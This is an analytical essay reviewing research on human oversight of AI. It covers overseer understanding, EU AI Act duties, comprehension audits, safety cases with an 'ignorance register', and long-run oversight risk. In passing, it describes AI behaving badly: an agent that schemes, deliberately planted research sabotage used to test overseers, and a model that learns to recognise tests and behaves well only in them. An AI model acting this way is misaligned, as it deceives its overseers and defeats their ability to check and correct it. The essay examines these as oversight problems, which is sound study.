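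They may be wrong about the timing. Inc. Russia reports that the letter lists several factors that could slow AI, including shortages of computing power and training data, and that many of its figures come from the developers' own assessments. A lack of evidence that a technique will work is also different from evidence that it will fail. But Möller and colleagues' account of safety implies that people exposed to a technology are less safe when those protecting them have so little evidence.

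A race of this kind could make P5 true in practice even if researchers could eventually understand every model. Suppose they need a year to understand a new model well enough to predict when it will fail, and companies replace their models every four months. By the time researchers understand one model, its third successor is already in use, so people are never using a model that anybody understands. More interpretability research would reduce the time needed to understand each model, and slower releases would give researchers more time to do it.

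## What must overseers understand, and how could that be tested?

If companies replace AI models faster than researchers can understand them, overseers will have to work with only a partial understanding of them. How much they need to understand depends on what their job involves.

### What the job requires

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists what an overseer needs, using the example of a senior radiologist who oversees a hospital's AI tool for finding bleeding in head scans. The relevant information has to reach her early enough for her to act on it. She has to notice it among everything else on her screen and interpret it correctly, for instance by working out whether three missed bleeds in a week are bad luck or a sign that the tool makes mistakes on images from a new scanner.

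She then has to be able to act, which takes authority, skill, a willingness to use them, and an intervention that is practical at the time. For example, permission to switch the tool off is of little use if nobody is free to read the scans without it.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection problem, in which the overseer decides how much evidence justifies stepping in. Suppose the tool misreads 10 scans in 1,000. If the radiologist questions 90 percent of the wrong readings and 5 percent of the correct ones, she catches nine mistakes and raises about 50 false alarms. She could cut the false alarms by questioning fewer readings, but she would probably miss more bleeds. To catch more mistakes without raising more false alarms, she needs better information or a better understanding of when the tool goes wrong, not just a reminder to be more careful.

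One person rarely sees enough to oversee a system alone. The radiologist can correct a single report, but only someone who compares thousands of reports may notice a slow rise in missed bleeds among elderly patients. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight between people who watch individual outputs, people who watch the system over time, and people who enforce the rules. They tried a template for planning this division in four fields, including air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. In hiring, it revealed that two overseers might each leave a decision to the other. The exercise shows that the template prompts useful questions, but the researchers did not measure whether the resulting oversight prevents harm.

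*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, which people often confuse. Control prevents failures, either through limits that engineers set beforehand or through a person who steps in while the system runs. Oversight, in the paper's narrower sense, mostly finds failures so that people can repair them or avoid repeating them. It can prevent a failure only if someone also has control. Oversight alone may be enough for a fraudulent payment, which a bank can often reverse the next day, but not for a fatal drug dose, which has to be prevented.

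The two tasks also require different knowledge. A car's fuel injection works too fast for anyone to supervise, but engineers can control it because they can specify in advance what it may do. When they can't specify that, they need someone who can judge the system's actions as they happen. Some systems allow neither, such as Manheim and Homewood's example of AI-written changes to complex software, whose effects even the software's developers often don't understand. Tests may catch some faults, but a person who merely watches the changes adds little.

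In their view, every kind of oversight depends on being able to detect failures. If a reviewer misses a failure by mistake, a second reviewer can catch it. But if she misses it because she doesn't understand enough to recognise it, more reviews of the same kind won't help. They conclude that supervision is sometimes insufficient, and that developers should have to argue in each case that it is sufficient, instead of just mentioning that a human is involved.

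### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns several of these conditions into legal duties. Companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and policing, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, spot anomalies, interpret its output, and avoid relying on that output automatically. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

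So under the law, overseers must know what a system can and cannot do, but they need not be able to explain how it works inside. The radiologist could meet this standard without knowing anything about the tool's parameters. But the Act does not specify how well she must understand the tool's limits or how to test her. Manheim and Homewood complain that the Act assumes oversight works without clearly defining what effective oversight requires, and Gaube and colleagues note that compliance is hard to test.

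These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other European safety laws cover, such as medical devices. General-purpose models have their own chapter of the Act, so Article 14 does not require researchers at an AI company to understand the code that their agents write for the next model.

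### Is there a minimum level of understanding?

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that oversight becomes an empty procedure below a certain level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. An overseer above the threshold can check more than whether an output sounds plausible, rebuild the main reasoning under time pressure when something goes wrong, and recognise when a task has gone outside safe limits and she should stop or call for help. Lin and colleagues think that strength in one of these abilities cannot make up for the loss of another.

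Overseers need to understand less than it may seem. A software engineer can oversee a program without remembering the programming language's grammar or being able to write the whole program herself, but she needs to know what must always be true while it runs, how it could fail, and why its designers built it that way. Similarly, a doctor may use AI to reach a diagnosis, but she should be able to list the plausible alternatives and notice when the patient's symptoms contradict the AI's answer.

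Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly as understanding declines. Normally the AI makes up for what its user has forgotten, so nobody notices a problem. When something unusual happens, the user has to work out which assumption failed, but can't. More reliable AI could make this worse, an irony Lisanne Bainbridge saw in automation.

This is plausible, but Lin and colleagues did not measure the threshold, and their graph of falling understanding is an illustration, not data. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, developers with an AI assistant learned less, but the trial did not establish how low a quiz score would have to be before oversight failed.

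Researchers could look for a threshold with the kind of unaided checks that Lin and colleagues recommend. They might give several hundred engineers a test on a program, then plant faults in it and count how many each engineer finds without AI. If engineers who score above 60 percent find most of the faults and those just below find almost none, there is a threshold. If success rises steadily with the score, people would still have to choose a minimum, but it would be more like the pass mark in a driving test, which is useful even though a driver who misses it by one point isn't helpless.

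An overseer who cannot reach the necessary level of understanding is there mainly to take the blame. Lin and colleagues say the employer should then redesign the work, change her role, or give the responsibility to someone who can meet it.

### Examining the people who approve AI's work

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a way to enforce such a standard inside AI companies. They also claim that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless", which is close to the argument about safeguards. Their main worry is that AI produces more than people can read, and they expect this volume to overwhelm oversight long before AI produces anything experts could not understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

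In a comprehension audit, independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of research, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The process has six stages.

1. The auditors spend time at the company learning its methods and systems.
2. They follow its research and look for signs that people are paying less attention, such as fewer comments on new code.
3. They choose a piece of work to examine, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They choose some pieces at random and others because they look risky.
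4. They study the work without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice and ask questions for perhaps 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find files but not to produce answers. The auditors then award a pass, a conditional pass or a fail.
5. A team that fails must pause any release that depends on the work until it can show that it understands it. It can appeal. If a unit keeps failing, the company suspends its right to release anything and withdraws the releases affected.
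6. The auditors and a review board look for trends across audits and revise the standards.

No single person has to know everything, but for each important aspect somebody on the team must be able to answer.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which Claude drafted and they edited. In one, a team has built a program that trains models with different settings and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. The auditors ask what happens if a training run stops early. The team leader says the program leaves it out. In fact, the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could be chosen as the best. Nobody knows whether this has already happened, and the team fails. Colleagues had reviewed every change to the code and the automatic tests had passed, so the usual records showed no problem.

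In the other case, an engineer gets an odd result, repeats the test, gets a normal result and dismisses the first without good reason. His team passes because he can say what he did and admits that he does not know the cause. The audit therefore tests whether people know what they have built, and a team that understands its work but judges it badly can still pass.

Random audits are good at finding widespread ignorance. If a share *f* of a company's projects would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding one. When only 5 percent would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. But if the danger lies in one project out of 1,000, 17 random audits have less than a 2 percent chance of including it, so the auditors would have to know which projects to audit.

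Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's. They admit that if the pilot found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy. The auditors could partly settle this by examining capable engineers who had never read the code. If those engineers passed too, the audits would be measuring confidence or general knowledge.

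### Are people still reading the code?

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, before AI agents wrote much code, with the nine months to June 2026. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted in a quarter rose from about 6,300 lines to 17,700.

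People still reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no trace of AI, much as in 2024. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more contributors. The number of comments reviewers left per thousand lines fell much more. By June 2026, it was at 46 percent of its early 2024 level for changes without traces of AI and 36 percent for changes with them.

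Review was weakest for 42 accounts that had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but less than 30 percent by 2026. The decline was smaller in a fixed set of active projects, where the share fell to about 40 percent.

These figures fit the worry that people still approve code but examine it less closely, but they don't establish it. If a reviewer writes four comments on a change of 1,000 lines and four on a change of 3,000, her comments per line fall by two-thirds, though she may have read both changes carefully. The line counts also include files generated by programs, which nobody needs to read. Many changes counted as "without AI" probably involved some AI, since the researchers could detect only the tools that leave a mark. Public projects may also differ from the private work of frontier laboratories. The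 figures do show that the rate of formal approval can stay steady while discussion falls sharply, so a company that reports only how many changes its staff approved discloses very little about oversight.

### Does it matter that nobody understands the model?

The auditors would expect a team to thoroughly understand the design of its work, how its code behaves and the process it followed. They would expect it to be reasonably familiar with its main findings and how it analysed them. The team would not need to know more than the rest of the industry about the inside of the model or the root causes of the model's behaviour.

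Without this exemption, every team would fail. But the exemption may conflict with Bodkin and colleagues' conclusion that approval is meaningful only if the approver "understands the system". If the system includes the trained model, their audit would pass approvals that are meaningless by their own standard. A team could explain every choice it made in training a model without knowing why the model occasionally lies to its users.

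The claim is more defensible if it covers only the code, data and experiments that go into making a model. People know how to understand these, and the harm from not understanding them is clear. The team that did not know unfinished runs could win had no way to tell whether its best model really was the best. Approving such work without understanding it is meaningless in practice, and a company can fix that by requiring people to understand what they approve.

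Even for code, "meaningless" is sometimes too strong. Mathematicians can reasonably accept the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading it, because trusted programs checked it. Bodkin and colleagues leave some room for this, since they reject AI review as a substitute for human understanding unless someone has proved it adequate, but most research code has no such proof.

The exemption weakens the claim as support for P2, the premise that protection requires understanding the technology itself. Bodkin and colleagues in effect accept that people can responsibly develop a model whose workings they do not understand, provided they understand what they did to it and how they tested it. Their standard for the model's internals could also slip without anyone noticing, because it follows industry norms. If every company's models become harder to understand, teams can know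 less and still pass.

### Recording what a decision-maker does not grasp

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ask what a chief executive should understand when deciding whether to use an AI system. She can't be expected to answer an auditor's questions about its code. The paper uses the idea of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but now that AI can write a convincing one, it may not show that anyone does.

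Their main example is RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work beside people in car factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. The danger is that the agent might make mistakes or scheme (secretly pursue aims its users do not share).

Barrett and colleagues say the overseer needs to understand four things: the safety argument; the system in its surroundings, including the agent, the checks on its code, the robots and the people near them; the decision itself, including who gets hurt if she is wrong; and why she is making this decision and not some other one. For each, she should be able to follow the reasoning, explain it in her own words, predict what would change under different circumstances, challenge it, and say how it would need revising.

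The last of the four mattered in the trial. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its model could not scheme well enough to cause severe harm. But the argument covered use inside Google, and Barrett and colleagues took "severe" to mean more than a billion dollars of damage. RobotCorp's limit was 10 million dollars. An executive who checked only whether the argument was sound could have approved the agent without noticing that the argument covered another company's use and a much higher damage threshold. The people playing RobotCorp's staff changed the decision instead, choosing to pay for better controls and more evidence and decide later whether to use the agent.

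Under what Barrett and colleagues call *warranted deference*, the executive may rely on other people's understanding, but she must say where she does so and why it is justified. She must know what part the engineers' tests play in the argument, even if she couldn't repeat them. This arrangement is Hardwig's chain of trust with a written record of each link. Barrett and colleagues leave open how an executive could justify a long chain, in which she trusts a technology chief, who trusts a head of research, who trusts the safety engineers.

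She also keeps a register of what she does not grasp and whether her decision depends on it. RobotCorp's might include these entries:

| What she does not grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| How the model produces code | No, if a separate device limits every robot's speed and force | Records the gap and goes ahead |
| How engineers tested that device | Yes | Relies on a named engineer and writes down why |
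| Whether the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test | Yes | Withholds approval until there is evidence |

The first entry treats the model much as an anaesthetist treats an anaesthetic, but it is only as reliable as the judgement in its middle column. If the agent also writes the software for the device that limits the robots, her decision does depend on the model, though she may not know enough to see this. A gap nobody has thought of will not appear in the register. Barrett and colleagues recommend checking every claim against a fixed list of prompts, as chemical engineers do when they look for hazards, which should catch some of these omissions.

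If the register fills with things she doesn't understand and her decision depends on them, she has a good reason to refuse. Barrett and colleagues remark that knowing we can't understand a very advanced AI system may itself be useful.

In the trial, a team of four played the roles over 12 weeks. Writing the statements exposed gaps even in the knowledge of people who had built the safety case. The team devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody took them, so there is no evidence yet that executives who pass make safer decisions.

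Companies can also test oversight more directly. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and others that companies should instruct an AI system to sabotage research and see whether anyone catches it. This measures whether overseers notice failures, which is what a guardian ultimately cares about, and it would expose an overseer who can talk fluently about a system but never notices when it fails. It reveals little about how overseers would handle kinds of sabotage that the testers did not think of. Examining what overseers understand may give some idea of that, so using both tests is better than using either alone.

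### Oversight that has to last

An overseer who passes every test this year may fail next year, when the system is more capable and its reasoning is harder to monitor. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne consider four ways humanity might survive powerful AI. Science might never produce AI powerful enough to destroy people, or governments might ban it. If such AI is built, its goals might give it no reason to destroy people, or people might reliably detect and disable systems that would. Oversight, the last of these, has to keep working for as long as such systems exist.

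Small risks add up over that time. If oversight has a 1 percent chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance that it fails at least once in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Keeping the risk over a century below 10 percent would require a yearly risk below about one in 950. By the rule of three, it would take nearly 3,000 years without a disaster to confirm such a rate from the record alone.

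The calculation assumes that the yearly risk never changes. If people learn from small failures and halve the yearly risk every ten years, starting from 1 percent, the total risk never exceeds about 18 percent. The yearly risk may also rise, if AI improves faster than oversight does. Not every failure would necessarily be a disaster, and oversight might be needed only for a few decades, until people learn to build systems whose goals they can trust.

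The same arithmetic applies to nuclear weapons, whose physics people understand very well, so the problem isn't unique to technologies that nobody comprehends. Comprehension matters because it is one of the main ways to reduce the yearly risk. People who can't find out why a safeguard nearly failed are less likely to strengthen it, and may have to rely on limiting what the system can reach.

### Could safeguards make the final failure worse?

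*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), by Cappelen, Hawthorne and Josh Dever, argues that safety measures increase the expected harm from AI if three assumptions hold. The first is that AI systems will eventually fail, the second is that more powerful systems do more harm when they fail, and the third is that safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. The analogy is a climber who is certain to fall eventually. She would slip near the ground and break an ankle without good equipment, but with it she climbs much higher and the fall kills her.

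Suppose an AI system without safeguards would fail early and kill 100 people. With safeguards, it would fail 20 years later and kill a million, unless the safeguards hold for good. The safeguards then reduce expected deaths only if their chance of holding for good is above 99.99 percent, and under the first assumption that chance is zero.

Even if failure is not inevitable, a 99 percent chance of lasting success in this example still leaves 10,000 expected deaths. Some safeguards, however, reduce the harm from a failure instead of postponing it. Lifeboats save passengers without keeping the ship afloat any longer, and a barrier that keeps an AI system away from power stations limits the damage whenever the system fails. Such measures can still do harm if they make people willing to build something more dangerous, just as a captain with plenty of lifeboats might sail closer to the ice.

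The argument also works only if the early failure changes what people do afterwards. If the climber goes straight back up once her broken ankle heals, she still faces the fatal fall, and leaving her equipment at home has gained her nothing. An early AI failure would help only if it led people to stop, slow down or build better protection. It might, since boiler explosions and air crashes did eventually lead to better rules. But if people can learn enough from a failure to make later systems safe, then a worse failure was not inevitable, and they could try to learn the same lessons from planted faults and near misses before anyone dies.

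The argument is strongest against safeguards that hide problems. Suppose a company trains a model until it stops misbehaving in tests, but the model has only learned to recognise the tests. The company sees fewer small failures, trusts the model with more, and loses the warnings that might have made it stop. By contrast, a safeguard that reports every near miss to people who can halt the work gives them reasons to stop while a failure would still do little harm.
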